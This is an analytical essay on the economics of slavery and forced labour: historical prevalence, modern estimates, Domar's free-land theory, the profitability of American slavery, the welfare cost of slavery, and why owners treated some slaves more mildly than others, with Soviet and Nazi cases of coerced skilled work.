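Hanson says foragers "didn't do slaves at all". That is roughly true of small bands that moved with their food supply and stored little, but not of the Tlingit, the Haida and other peoples of the Pacific Northwest Coast, who lived by fishing, hunting and gathering. They took captives in raids and kept them and their children as slaves. Early visitors' counts are unreliable, but slaves may have made up a fifth or more of the people in some villages.

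The enslaved share of a population on one date can also hide how many people were enslaved over time. Suppose that a plantation has 100 slaves, and that each year five die and the owner buys five more. After twenty years he has enslaved 200 people, but never more than 100 at once. The sugar islands worked somewhat like this. Allain gives an estimate of 12.5 million Africans carried off between 1501 and 1866, most of them to sugar plantations, and Engerman and colleagues put the share that went to mainland North America at no more than 8 per cent. By 1860 the United States nevertheless held about half of all the slaves in the Americas, because its slave population grew by births.

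These figures don't measure how many people were willing to own slaves. In 1860 about 25 per cent of Southern families owned slaves, down from 36 per cent in 1830. A prime field hand cost about 1,500 dollars in New Orleans just before the Civil War, and many farmers without slaves probably could not have raised the money. We therefore can't infer that the other three-quarters of families were morally reluctant to own slaves.

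### How many people are in slavery now

Hanson put the present share of the world's population in slavery at about 0.3 per cent, "mostly in forms of debt bondage". The newest worldwide estimate, for 2021, is from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), a report by the UN's International Labour Organization and International Organization for Migration and the human rights group Walk Free. It puts 49.6 million people, or 0.64 per cent of the world's population, in modern slavery on any given day. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages.

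Hanson's figure is close to the 0.35 per cent of humanity in forced labour alone. Forced labour is also the fairer comparison with the past, because counts of slaves in Rome or South Carolina did not include wives married against their will. By this measure slavery is now rare as a share of humanity, though the 27.6 million people in forced labour are almost seven times the number of slaves in the United States in 1860.

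His remark about debt bondage has less support. TRT World's *More than 40 million people were victims of modern slavery last year*, which covers the previous estimate, says that half of those in forced labour were working off a debt. The 2022 figure was one-fifth, according to a summary in the People's Archive of Rural India's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*. The two figures may not be comparable, because the ILO, Walk Free and the IOM changed their methods and advise caution about comparing such breakdowns.

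An adult counts as being in forced labour if they work without free and informed consent and someone uses threats or other coercion to make them work. The most common form of coercion is withholding wages, which 36 per cent of those in forced labour had experienced. An employer who owes a bricklayer three months' pay can often keep him working for a fourth month without confining him. Violence and confinement are less common. The estimate excludes ordinary military service but includes abuses of conscription, which account for 27 per cent of the 3.9 million people whom states force to work.

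One dispute about the estimate is over the term "modern slavery", which ILO, Walk Free and IOM acknowledge has no legal definition. They also do not separately count slavery as the 1926 treaty defines it. Allain has criticised a similar term, "contemporary forms of slavery", because a United Nations working group stretched it to cover honour killings and street children until it overshadowed the treaty definitions. Many people in the estimate would probably not be slaves under the 1926 treaty, and almost none are anyone's legal property, so today's 0.35 per cent and South Carolina's 57 per cent measure different things.

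Modern slavery is also hard to measure. Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* is based on 77,914 interviews, with surveys in 68 countries for forced labour and 75 for forced marriage. If 3.5 people in every thousand are in forced labour, a random sample of that size would include only about 270 of them. The researchers used cases from a five-year period, which gave them more data, but they then had to estimate how many people were affected on a typical day.

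Earlier estimates varied widely by source. TRT World cites Walk Free's 2016 figure of 45.8 million slaves and an ILO figure of 21 million people in forced labour. Houtan Homayounpour, an ILO specialist, warned that the estimate published in 2017 could not be compared with these older ones to measure progress or failure, because the definitions, data and methods had all changed.

In an interview quoted in Editorji's *50 million people lived in modern slavery last year*, the campaigner Grace Forrest, Walk Free's founding director, called the newest total "undoubtedly conservative" because it misses some child marriages and some of the worst child labour. The total could therefore be too low for the broad definition of slavery it uses, even if it is too high for a strict one.

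### The end of legal slavery

The change in the law is much clearer than the change in numbers. Engerman and colleagues' table of emancipations includes Vermont, whose constitution prohibited slavery in 1777, and Brazil, which abolished it in 1888. Progress between those dates was uneven. France abolished slavery in its territories in 1794, but Napoleon repealed the law in 1802, and France did not finally abolish slavery until 1848. New Jersey began gradual emancipation in 1804 and still reported 18 slaves in 1860. Abolition took longer in parts of Africa and the Middle East. Saudi Arabia ended legal slavery in 1962, and Mauritania did so in 1981.

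A general reluctance to enslave others cannot explain this record. Slavery was common in many places for thousands of years, among people presumably as capable of pity as people today. Slaves were seldom a majority, but they made up nearly the whole population of some sugar islands. Then, within about two centuries, legal slavery ended almost everywhere. An explanation based on sympathy must account for why pity did so little to prevent slavery for so long, and one based on efficiency must account for why owners found slaves worth having in some places but not others.

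## When forced labour pays the owner

Suppose a farmer can pay a man 70 a year to produce goods worth 100. If the farmer could force him to work instead, the man would produce only 90, but the farmer would spend just 40 on his upkeep and 10 on guarding him. The farmer would then keep 40 instead of 30, so he would earn more by using force even though the farm would produce less.

The farmer who uses forced labour saves the difference between the wage and the upkeep, which is 30 here, but lost output and guarding cost him 20. Coercion pays whenever the saving is larger than the cost. If the going wage were only 55, the saving would be 15, and the farmer would rather hire.

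This calculation leaves out feelings, so it can help show how far incentives alone explain why slavery was common in some places and times and rare in others. We would expect owners to want slaves where free workers are expensive, and to lose interest where free workers' wages are little above subsistence.

### Free land and serfdom

The economist Evsey Domar used this idea to explain why Russian peasants lost their freedom when they did. They were free before 1550, but a hundred years later they were serfs who could not leave their landlords. Domar presented his explanation in a 1969 conference paper, *The Causes of Slavery*, which a journal published in 1970 as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*. He treated serfdom and slavery as interchangeable for this purpose.

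Domar's argument starts with a country where anyone can have good land and farming takes little besides labour. If a man can produce 100 on his own farm, a landowner has to pay him 100 to hire him, which leaves the landowner nothing. Such a country will consist of family farms. A few larger estates can hire workers at a profit because they have livestock, cleared land or unusually good soil, but a good worker can soon save or borrow enough to start his own farm. Domar thought the American North had been much like this.

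Now suppose that the government gives all the land to a small class of landowners. They still cannot live off it, because they have to compete for labour. A peasant whose landlord offers 60 can go to a neighbour who offers 70, and the bidding continues until the wage is close to 100. The competition ends only when the government forbids peasants to move, which lets landlords take most of what the peasants produce above subsistence. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three.

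Russia fits this argument well. Moscow spent 50 of the 103 years before 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and its taxes could not support the armies, so the state paid its soldiers in land. Meanwhile, peasants were leaving the centre of the country for better soil along the Volga, which Moscow began to conquer in 1552. The great magnates could outbid the soldiers for the peasants who remained, so the soldiers pressed for limits on peasants' movement, which the government gradually imposed. As late as the first half of the nineteenth century, novelists described a Russian landowner's standing by the number of "souls" he owned and seldom mentioned how much land he had.

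The same reasoning suggests how serfdom or slavery could end even if nobody objected to it. As the population grows, land becomes scarce and wages fall towards subsistence, until a hired worker costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble. Domar remarked that slaves then become free "provided they stay poor". Hanson expects slavery to be hardly profitable among emulations for the same reason.

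Domar acknowledged that his theory had trouble with several cases. The American North had plenty of land and few slaves, and he could not say why. In the Russian Ukraine, serfdom arrived in the eighteenth century, after the free land had gone. The worst case was England after 1348, when the Black Death made labour much scarcer. By his theory, serfdom should have returned, but it did not. Domar considered whether landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but English wool exports fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400. He fell back on a political explanation, that landlords never put united pressure on the government because their interests differed. Those who had lost most of their peasants wanted other landlords' peasants to be free to move, while those who had lost few did not.

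Domar conceded a lot by taking the government's behaviour as given and asking historians to explain it. Scarce labour can explain why landowners want to coerce people, but not whether they get the laws they need to do it.

Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right*, tested the argument on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Villages with more land per worker had more coercion on balance, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Since all the villages belonged to one serf society, politics and law varied much less among them than between England and Russia. That makes the test cleaner, but it shows how hard landlords pressed people who were already serfs and offers little evidence on why some countries had serfs at all.

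### When scarce workers can escape

A shortage of labour gives employers a stronger wish to coerce workers, but it also gives workers better chances elsewhere. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models both effects.

In the model, an employer decides how much to spend on "guns", a term that covers weapons, guards, friendly courts and confiscated papers, and offers the worker terms. If the worker refuses, he suffers some harm, which increases with the employer's guns, and then escapes to his outside option, the best alternative available to him. If he accepts, he chooses how hard to work, and harder work makes success more likely. The employer pays him if he succeeds and may punish him if he fails.

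An employer who threatens a worker with guns makes it more painful to refuse the job, so he can offer a lower wage. Because he pays only when the worker succeeds, his saving depends on how often that happens. A threat that lowers the wage by 5 saves him 45 over ten attempts if the worker succeeds nine times, but only 25 if the worker succeeds five times. Harder work makes success more likely, so force is worth most to an employer who wants a lot of effort.

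High effort is expensive to get from a worker with a good outside option, because the employer has to pay him more for every success. The employer therefore settles for less effort, and since guns would then save him less in wages, he buys fewer of them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky admit that this is surprising at first, since one might expect an employer to use more threats against a worker who has better reasons to leave.

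A shortage of labour therefore encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, and discourages it by raising what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a plague raises the value of a serf's work from 100 to 120. If it also raises what he could earn in a nearby town from 50 to 80, the difference between the two falls from 50 to 40, and his lord will coerce him less. If there are almost no towns, and what he could earn elsewhere rises only to 55, the difference grows to 65, and his lord will coerce him more.

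Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to explain why scarce labour was followed by freedom in western Europe and by a "second serfdom" in the east. Eastern landlords could sell grain to western buyers at high prices, and their peasants had only a few weak towns to flee to. The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it against data. Because the theory is compatible with either outcome, it explains little without separate measurements of prices and outside options. It does at least correct a simple reading of Domar, since high wages tempt an employer to use force only if he can stop the worker from leaving to earn them.

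### Profits in the American South

Economists argued for almost two centuries about whether slave owners made money. According to Econlib's encyclopedia entry on slavery, Adam Smith thought slave labour was the most expensive kind, and that owners preferred it anyway because they loved to domineer. In 1918 the historian U. B. Phillips compared trends in slave and cotton prices and concluded that slavery in the South had become unprofitable. Alfred Conrad and John Meyer disputed this in a 1958 article that started the statistical study of American slavery. After more than thirty further publications, economists accepted that slavery had been profitable. The average return was 8 to 10 per cent a year, about the same as on other American investments.

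Slavery can look no more profitable to an owner than other investments because the price of slaves already includes most of the gain. If an owner makes 40 a year from a slave, in a country where money earns 8 per cent, he will not sell him for less than 500. The next owner pays 500, receives 40 a year, and so earns 8 per cent. Domar noted that such a buyer will complain about the cost of slaves and doubt that slavery pays. The profit has gone to whoever owned the slave when his price rose, or to whoever first enslaved him.

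In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman claimed that slave plantations were 40 per cent more efficient than free farms in the North and that planters used less force, and more rewards, than people had supposed. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea pointed out that the second claim makes the first hard to explain. Employers of free workers can offer rewards too, so rewards could not have given planters an advantage. Fogel and Engerman later put more weight on the gang system, in which closely supervised groups worked at a forced pace and did as much in 35 minutes as a free farmer did in an hour.

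Evidence from after emancipation supports Fenoaltea's point. Black men worked 15 to 20 per cent fewer hours than they had as slaves, and black women 40 to 55 per cent fewer, partly because they now looked after their own households. Very few plantations tried to run on wages. If planters had got their high output mainly by good management, they could have continued to do so with paid workers.

The farmer in the opening example lost 10 in output by using force, whereas the cotton planter apparently gained output. *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025) puts the yearly value of farm labour in 1860 at 40 dollars per person on free Southern farms and 60 dollars on slave farms, counting adults and children together. This 50 per cent advantage is from the upper end of existing estimates. Upkeep came to about 30 dollars, which left the owner with 30, before any guarding costs not included in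 upkeep.

Slavery was profitable partly because other people, many of them poor, bore some of that guarding cost. Most Southern states made able-bodied white men serve in slave patrols, hire a substitute or pay a fine, whether or not they owned slaves. The economist Jeffrey Hummel valued this service at $4.5 million a year. Federal law also obliged the free states to return runaways. In the opening example, the farmer uses force only if the man's output stays above 80. If the county guards the man at no charge to the farmer, that threshold falls to 70.

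### Why slaves seldom bought their freedom

The opening example has so far left out the burden on the worker. Suppose he would accept no less than 70 a year for the free job, but would not willingly live and work as a slave for less than 120. Slavery then yields 90 in output at a cost of 10 for the guards and 120 for the slave, so the surplus is −40. His upkeep does not change this total, because the owner loses what the slave receives. Freedom yields 100 at a cost of 70, so the surplus is 30. Ending the man's slavery would therefore make him and the owner better off by a combined 70 a year.

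The man could not offer his owner enough to buy his freedom. As a free man he would earn 70 a year and, if he lived on 40, could save 30. The owner makes 40 a year from him, so would lose by the deal even if the man handed over all his savings for the rest of his life. At 8 per cent, the man could raise 375 towards a price of 500. Freedom is worth much more than that to him, but most of what he would gain is relief from fear, pain and exhaustion, which doesn't give him money to pay the owner.

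The opposite bargain would fail too. If the man were free to begin with, the farmer would have to offer him 120 to become a slave, but would make a loss by offering more than 80, so whoever has the right at the start keeps it. Hornbeck and Logan make the same point about real slaves and owners. Slavery can therefore last for centuries without being efficient when everyone is counted.

The example assumes that the owner cannot replace the slave. If he could hire a free man for the same job at 70, he would still make 30 a year, and would lose only 10 a year by letting the slave go. He should then be glad to accept 30 a year for the slave's freedom. This may be one reason why slaves in ancient Rome and Latin America, where the law allowed it, often bought their freedom. In the American South, where slaves rarely could, other obstacles must also have mattered.

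A slave who could earn enough as a free man to repay the price of his freedom over ten years still needed a loan to buy it, and few slaves could borrow the money. The law was also an obstacle, since by the Civil War seven slave states had forbidden owners to free a slave unless the legislature approved the individual case.

These laws stopped owners from selling slaves their freedom even when the sale would have been profitable. Slaveholders supported them because a free black community nearby made it easier for slaves to run away. An owner who sold one man his freedom kept all of the price, while his neighbours bore much of the risk that their own slaves would escape. In Delaware and Maryland, where free black communities grew after the Revolution, the threat of escape led more owners to free their slaves, and by 1860 about 90 per cent of black people in Delaware were free. The small number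 of slaves freed further south is therefore poor evidence about how owners felt, because the laws stopped some who wanted to free a slave, whether out of pity or for money.

### How much slavery cost the enslaved

Hornbeck and Logan have tried to estimate the total loss from slavery. They argue that earlier economists focused on how much of a slave's output the owner kept and overlooked a larger cost, which was what slaves endured to produce it.

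Their formula for the gain from freeing one person is c − r, where c is the total cost of a year of slavery to the slave, and r is the total cost of his labour to the owner, including upkeep and a year's return on the purchase price. They assume that employers use labour until one more worker adds output worth only what he costs. Freeing a slave then reduces output from r to the free wage, w, and the cost of labour from c to w. The net gain is (w − r) − (w − c), which simplifies to c − r because the wage cancels out.

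In the example, c is 120 and r is 90, made up of 40 for upkeep, 10 for guards and 40 for the return on the price. The formula gives 30, but the full gain was 70. The difference is the 30 that an employer makes on a free worker and the 10 that he no longer spends on guards, which Hornbeck and Logan leave out.

They set r at 60 dollars for the South in 1860 and multiplied the difference by four million slaves. The result depends almost entirely on c, which they estimated in several ways.

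| Basis for the yearly cost of enslavement | Cost per slave | Gain as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang labour | $100 | 3.8% |
| Gang labour plus the slave's remaining time | $180 | 12% |
| Value of life at 100 times a $40 income | $280 | 21% |
| Value of life at 150 times a $40 income | $420 | 35% |
| Value of life at 200 times a $40 income | $560 | 48% |
| Value of life at 150 times a $130 income | $1,365 | 125% |

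The lowest figure is based on wages offered after the war. Landowners offered freed people about two and a half times the ordinary rate to keep working in gangs, and most still refused, so the cost to them of gang work alone must have been more than 100 dollars. The second estimate adds compensation for slaves' lack of control over their hours outside work.

The others use the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from the pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. If a miner wants an extra year and a half's pay to accept an additional one-in-a-hundred chance of dying that year, the value is 150 times his yearly income. For an income of 40 dollars, that is 6,000 dollars, or 420 dollars a year at 7 per cent interest. Subtracting 60 and multiplying by four million gives 1.44 billion dollars, or 35 per cent of the country's GDP.

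Hornbeck and Logan's summary puts the gain from emancipation at 4 to 35 per cent, worth 7 to 60 years of technological progress at the pace of the time, but omits their two highest estimates. In the summary of an earlier draft of *One Giant Leap*, Hornbeck and Logan (2023) claimed that emancipation "caused a 35% increase in US aggregate productivity". The newer wording is more careful, since output fell after emancipation and the gain appears in no national accounts. In *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation Really Mean?*, DeLong (2023) points out that the gain is a net figure, equal to about a year's output of the slave states. The former slaves gained more, because the figure subtracts what slaveholders lost.

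There are good reasons to doubt the higher estimates. They take the value of a statistical life, which is inferred from the extra pay free workers accept for small risks of death, and apply it to the certainty of being a slave. They also count the full yearly value of a life as the slave's loss, which treats slavery as being as bad for him as death. Hornbeck and Logan cite former slaves who said they would rather die than go back, and others who endured slavery for their families or in the hope of freedom. The second group evidently still found something in their lives worth keeping. Hornbeck and Logan accept that the figure could be too high or too low. The choice of income matters even more than the multiple. Valuing a slave's life by the average American income, rather than by that of a free Southern farm, raises the gain from 35 to 125 per cent, and it is hard to see what evidence could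 show which is right.

The lowest estimate is much more secure, because it rests on work that people actually turned down, and it leaves out whippings, sales and the loss of children. According to the Econlib entry, Fogel and Engerman's own figures also imply that gang labour cost the South a net 74 million dollars in 1850, about 10 per cent of the region's income. That is close to Hornbeck and Logan's lowest estimate of 11 per cent of slave-state output, though both rely on the same evidence about gang wages. Slavery could in principle have been efficient if owners had extracted enough, but by Hornbeck and Logan's main estimate, the average slave would then have had to sell for about 5,600 dollars. The actual average was probably no more than 750.

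Economists disagree more about whether slavery raised total output. Hornbeck and Logan assume that a freed slave produces less. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) uses 1860 data to estimate that abolition raises GDP by 9.1 per cent. Output rises in the model because many former slaves leave farming and move north to work in manufacturing and services. Most freed people actually stayed in the South for decades, so the model may be a better guide to what slavery prevented than to what emancipation achieved. In the model, slaveholders lose all their profit from slavery and free workers lose 0.7 per cent of their welfare, while the welfare of the enslaved rises by about 1,200 per cent.

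Slavery may also have harmed people who were neither owners nor slaves, and a planter deciding whether to buy another slave had no reason to count that harm. In *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, Bleakley and Rhode (2024) compared places on either side of the border between free and slave states. They found weaker economic performance but higher wages where slavery was legal. They take the higher wages as a sign that free workers disliked living in a slave society and wanted extra pay to do so. Conversable Economist's *How Slavery Held Back Growth Looking Across the River* (2026) repeats Abraham Lincoln's 1854 remark that slave states were places for poor white people to leave.

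### Would modern slaves be more profitable?

Caplan's claim that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers do is stronger than it may look. The further wages rise above subsistence, the more output an owner can lose by using force before hiring becomes more profitable. Suppose an accountant produces 100,000 a year and earns 80,000. An owner could keep her alive and reasonably healthy for 20,000 and guard her for 10,000, which together is 50,000 less than her wage. Forcing her to work would therefore be more profitable than hiring her unless her output fell by more than half. In the opening example of the farmer, the limit was only a fifth.

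Hanson inferred that enslaving modern workers would not be much more profitable than employing them. For that to be true of the accountant, her output under threat would have to fall to half its current level or lower, approximately. A drop that large is possible, but it is a demanding assumption, and evidence that frightened people work somewhat worse does not establish it.

Economic growth can make free workers more productive without making slavery unprofitable. Domar noted that better technology may widen a free worker's productivity advantage over a slave, but it also raises the free wage, and he found no general reason for the advantage to grow faster than the wage. The cotton gin, for example, made slavery more profitable. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, more productive employers use more force, which supports Caplan, but they use less force on workers with better alternatives. Modern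 workers usually have both productive employers and good alternatives.

The same model suggests a cost that would not show in a single year's accounts. A forced worker who becomes more useful to his employer invites more coercion, so he has reason to avoid learning anything that helps that employer in particular, and to learn whatever would help him leave. Someone who enslaved today's accountants would get people who had trained while free. The next generation might train much less willingly, and the first owners' profits would then be a poor guide to later ones.

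Later owners would also have to pay for their slaves. If an enslaved accountant yielded 70,000 a year after upkeep and guarding, the price would rise until buyers earned no more than on other investments, and most of the gain would go to the original captors. Caplan's claim is therefore best understood as describing what owners could take from workers, not the return on buying one.

The cost of guarding workers depends on the law. Someone who enslaved an accountant today would have to hide her from the police, whereas planters could call on patrols to recapture people who escaped. So the fact that slavery is unprofitable under present law is no evidence that it would be unprofitable if the law supported it, and Caplan would say that sympathy helped change the law. Whether he is right about the profits depends mostly on how much skilled work people do under threat. Threats raised output in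 cotton picking, but that is a poor guide to their effect on skilled work.

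## Why some slaves were treated better than others

A slave who cooked, built furniture or kept a shop in town usually had an easier life than one who hoed cane. Owners tended to feed such slaves better, whip them less and free them more often. The law gave owners much the same power over both groups, so these differences help show what restrained owners when the law did not.

### Contact, care and ignorance

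Caplan attributes the better treatment of domestic slaves to sympathy, but that of slaves in workshops and towns to their owners' ignorance. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, groups domestic slaves with slaves in complex jobs and slaves who had good chances to escape or do damage. In complex jobs, he 
says, a good result depends on attentiveness, pleasantness or judgement.

| Explanation | Whom owners would treat mildly | What would count against it |
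|---|---|---|
| Sympathy from daily contact | Slaves who live close to the owner, whatever their work | Cruelty in the house, or mildness towards slaves whom the owner rarely sees |
| The needs of careful work | Slaves whose mistakes or spite could ruin something valuable | Frequent use of pain in delicate work |
| Owners' ignorance | Slaves whose performance the owner cannot judge | Mild treatment where the owner can easily check the work |

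Many well-known cases fit more than one explanation. In *Escravidão “suave” no Brasil*, Versiani (2007) partly defends Brazilian slavery's reputation for being gentle. He argues that coercion raised output on large farms but was generally inefficient on small ones, and that small holdings prevailed in various regions and periods of Brazil. But sympathy would predict gentler treatment on small farms too, because an owner with three slaves knows them personally. Estates with absent owners also fit both explanations. Hanson notes that distant owners' slaves were more often worked to death, and he blames managers whose pay depended on immediate production. Caplan could answer that these owners felt less sympathy because they did not have to see the slaves die.

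### Effort and care

*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea 1984) explains the differences in treatment by what each job requires. Every job takes effort and care, but carrying ore is nearly all effort, while pruning a vine is mostly care. A slave who fears a beating will carry more ore, but fear also makes him anxious and resentful, so he may prune badly by accident or on purpose. An owner who relies on pain must therefore also pay for close supervision. This is cheap for a gang, because planters divided cultivation into simple tasks that an overseer or driver could supervise minutely (National Humanities Center). Supervising a cabinetmaker costs more, so his owner does better to offer him rewards, which may include freedom.

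The psychology is plausible, though some of the evidence for it is weak. Fenoaltea cites a claim that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, which military historians now doubt. He also cites a machine-shop foreman at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts, which introduced new management methods in the years before the First World War. The foreman complained that the more often the men were punished for mistakes, the more terrified they became, until they doubted they could read the drawings correctly. He was hardly neutral, since he also said the new methods made his own work harder.

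At Potosí, a silver mine in what is now Bolivia, forced workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. Ironworks owners in Maryland and Virginia seem to have preferred paying slaves for good work to whipping them, unlike mine owners in the same states. Neither ironworkers nor miners lived in the owner's house, so daily contact with the owner is unlikely to explain the difference in treatment.

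Fenoaltea also compares how much damage a farm slave could do. In the American South, the property that a careless or spiteful slave could easily harm, such as buildings, animals and tools, came to about 200 dollars per slave, a quarter of an average slave's price. In Roman Italy, planting a vineyard cost about 2,000 sesterces per *iugerum* (roughly a quarter of a hectare). A slave cost about the same and could tend five *iugera*, so he was responsible for vines worth five times his own price. Columella, a Roman writer on farming, accordingly advised against chain gangs, wanted an overseer who could manage men without cruelty, and would let slaves rest in the infirmary even if they were only pretending to be ill.

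This explanation can become circular, because it is easy to decide that a job needed care after learning that owners were mild. Slave miners in the Chocó, a gold region of Colombia, often gained their freedom, which looks like an exception to the rule about mines. Fenoaltea replies that they washed gold out of river gravel, which takes more care than strength. He may be right, but the theory would be more convincing if he had classified the work without knowing how many miners went free.

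Employers who wanted to be kind are a better test. The Society for the Propagation of the Gospel, an Anglican missionary body, owned the Codrington sugar plantations on Barbados and hoped to bind masters and servants by affection. Yet in 1827 its drivers still whipped slaves in the fields, including women. The mill owner Robert Owen, by contrast, banned the beating of children in his factories and made high profits every year. He was apparently able to keep treating his workers kindly because it cost him little money. The comparison is imperfect, since Owen ran his own business and the Society was across the Atlantic from its slaves.

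### When a beating costs less than a bonus

Fenoaltea's argument depends on how pain affects the quality of work. A simpler factor, what the worker could do if he left, can also make pain a cheaper or more expensive incentive.

Suppose that a worker succeeds nine times in ten if he tries and five times in ten if he doesn't, and that he dislikes trying as much as losing $8. Trying raises his chance of success by four-tenths, so he will try only if success leaves him at least $20 better off than failure. The employer can pay a $20 bonus for each success, which costs him $18 on average. Or he can threaten to punish each failure with a beating that the worker dislikes as much as losing $20. If the worker cannot leave, the employer saves the whole $18 by using the threat instead of the bonus.

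If the worker has another job worth 10 to him, the bonus is just enough to keep him, because 18 minus 8 for the discomfort of trying leaves 10. An employer who uses beatings must now pay a flat wage of 20, which is 2 more than the bonus costs. Of that wage, 10 matches the other job, 8 makes up for the discomfort, and 2 makes up for the one time in ten when the worker tries, fails and is beaten anyway.

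*Why Were Workers Whipped* (Chwe 1990) uses a similar model to show that employers inflict pain on workers who have bad alternatives. It applies the model to the factories of the industrial revolution, where overseers beat children but not adults because children, unlike adults, usually could not leave.

The model may also explain why owners were milder in cities, where a slave could more easily find paid work or disappear into a free black neighbourhood. It explains little about how owners treated house slaves, because a cook's legal alternatives were as bad as a field hand's. If an owner treated his cook better, he must have had some other reason.

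### What the owner could not see

Harsh quotas work poorly when an owner knows too little about the work. On Econlib, Caplan imagines owners who threaten to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output and then have to kill nine-tenths of their slaves. More realistically, an owner might set a quota too high and punish people who did their best, or set it too low and get less output than he could.

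The legal economist Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci similarly argues in *Slavery and Information* (2013) that owners offered freedom because they lacked information their slaves had. Suppose a slave panning for gold finds 10 grains on a good day and 4 on a bad one. If he hands over 4, his owner can't tell whether the day was bad or he hid the other 6, so whipping him could punish him for bad luck. If the owner lets him put part of anything above 4 towards his freedom, the slave has a reason to hand over the rest. Dari-Mattiacci found that in both Rome and the Atlantic colonies, slaves whose work was hard for owners to judge had a better chance of becoming free.

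Gold washing and most skilled trades therefore fit this account as well as they fit Fenoaltea's, because careful work is often hard to judge. Cooking helps distinguish the two accounts because it takes care, but the owner can judge the results every evening. If owners held back from punishment mainly because they couldn't tell how well a slave had worked, they would be ready to punish cooks.

Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, described such a household in *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861). When the master disliked a dish, he had the cook whipped or made her eat all of it in front of him. He saw her constantly and her work was delicate, but neither protected her. One household is weak evidence about the average, but this one fits the explanation based on ignorance better than those based on contact or care.

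### Whippings in the field and the house

The best-known record of punishment on an American plantation is the diary of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana cotton planter. Fogel and Engerman counted 160 whippings in about two years, or 0.7 per hand per year. They stressed that about half the hands were not whipped, which they took as support for their milder picture of plantation life.

In *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975), the historian Herbert Gutman found that Barrow had 129 slaves, not the roughly 200 that Fogel and Engerman had reported, so the whippings fell on fewer people. If half of those 129 worked in the field, each field hand was whipped about 1.2 times a year on average. Gutman also objected to using an average at all. The same 160 whippings come to one every four or five days, and a slave who saw or heard about a whipping that often could be afraid without being whipped himself,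 so a low rate may even mean that the threat was working.

Barrow's diary fits the incentive explanations fairly well. Cotton is easy to weigh, and Barrow often punished people for picking too little or for leaving dirt in it. The diary fits poorly with Caplan's remark that owners chose overseers for their lack of sympathy, because Barrow lived on the plantation, knew the people he whipped, disliked overseers and did much of the managing himself.

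Frederick Douglass, who lived on a Maryland plantation and in Baltimore before he escaped in 1838, wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) that a city slave was almost a free man compared with a plantation slave. He thought this was because city slaveholders were ashamed to let neighbours who owned no slaves hear screams, and above all did not want a reputation for starving anyone. On this explanation, owners did not need to feel sympathy themselves, as long as they cared what their sympathetic neighbours thought of them. This concern did not protect every city slave. Across the street from Douglass's home in Baltimore, a Mrs Hamilton kept a whip beside her chair and used it on two enslaved young women, one of them about fourteen, as they passed.

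Douglass also described how someone could stop being kind to a slave they still saw every day. Sophia Auld, his mistress in Baltimore, had never owned a slave before and at first treated him much as she would any child. She taught him the alphabet until her husband forbade it, and later became angrier than her husband whenever she saw Douglass with a newspaper.

Jacobs and Douglass wrote to turn readers against slavery and had reason to choose striking cases. But the historian Thavolia Glymph gathered many more accounts of violent mistresses in *Out of the House of Bondage* (2008). A domestic slave was within reach whenever someone in the family was in a bad temper, and a woman who slept in the house could hardly avoid a master who wanted sex with her. Caplan could still be right that contact made owners kinder on average. But the accounts show that contact also gave owners more chances to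 hurt slaves, so the better food and clothing of house slaves are a poor measure of how well owners treated them.

### Skilled prisoners under Stalin and Hitler

Slave societies offer few examples of people who did advanced technical work under serious threats. Thomas B, commenting on Caplan's Econlib post, argued that slavery may work for picking cotton, where nobody can slack without getting caught, but not where creativity matters. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both forced skilled people to work.

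In the late 1930s, Stalin's secret police arrested many Soviet aircraft designers and then put some of them to work in prison design bureaus. Vladimir Petlyakov's team designed the aircraft that became the Pe-2 dive bomber, of which Soviet factories built more than 11,000. Andrei Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2, which first flew in January 1941 while Tupolev was still a prisoner. These designers did complex work under coercion, but they were also treated better than other prisoners, much as clever slaves in Rome could be. They had books and far better food than men in the labour camps, worked with their old colleagues, and could hope for release if their aircraft flew well. Petlyakov went free in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941.

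The Soviet bomb project, Caplan's example of effective terror, also used rewards. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how the physicists worked in fear under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, but also how Stalin rewarded them with benefits including higher pay and, after the successful test in August 1949, cars, country houses and large prizes. Refusing to take part was not always fatal. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the most distinguished physicists in the country, complained to Stalin about Beria in 1945 and asked to leave the project. He lost his institute and spent years in disgrace at his country house.

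The speed of the Soviet bomb project is weak evidence that terror works. The Soviets took four years after Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority, while the Americans, whose scientists could resign, took about three after the army took charge of their project. The Americans had more money and had not just fought a war on their own soil, but the Soviets had a detailed description of the American design from spies. With so many differences, nobody can say whether fear sped up or delayed the Soviet bomb, or by how much. Caplan's example does show that frightened people can do brilliant work when they also expect large rewards.

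In 1941 the German chemical company I.G. Farben agreed to pay the SS 3 marks a day for each unskilled prisoner from Auschwitz and 4 marks for each skilled one, estimating that a prisoner would do 75 per cent of a normal German worker's output. The agreement shows that an employer could want prisoners even when it expected a quarter less output from them. The prisoners were starved and beaten, and their output fell well below the estimate. Most of them did construction work, so the shortfall does not show that terror harms skilled work more than it harms digging.

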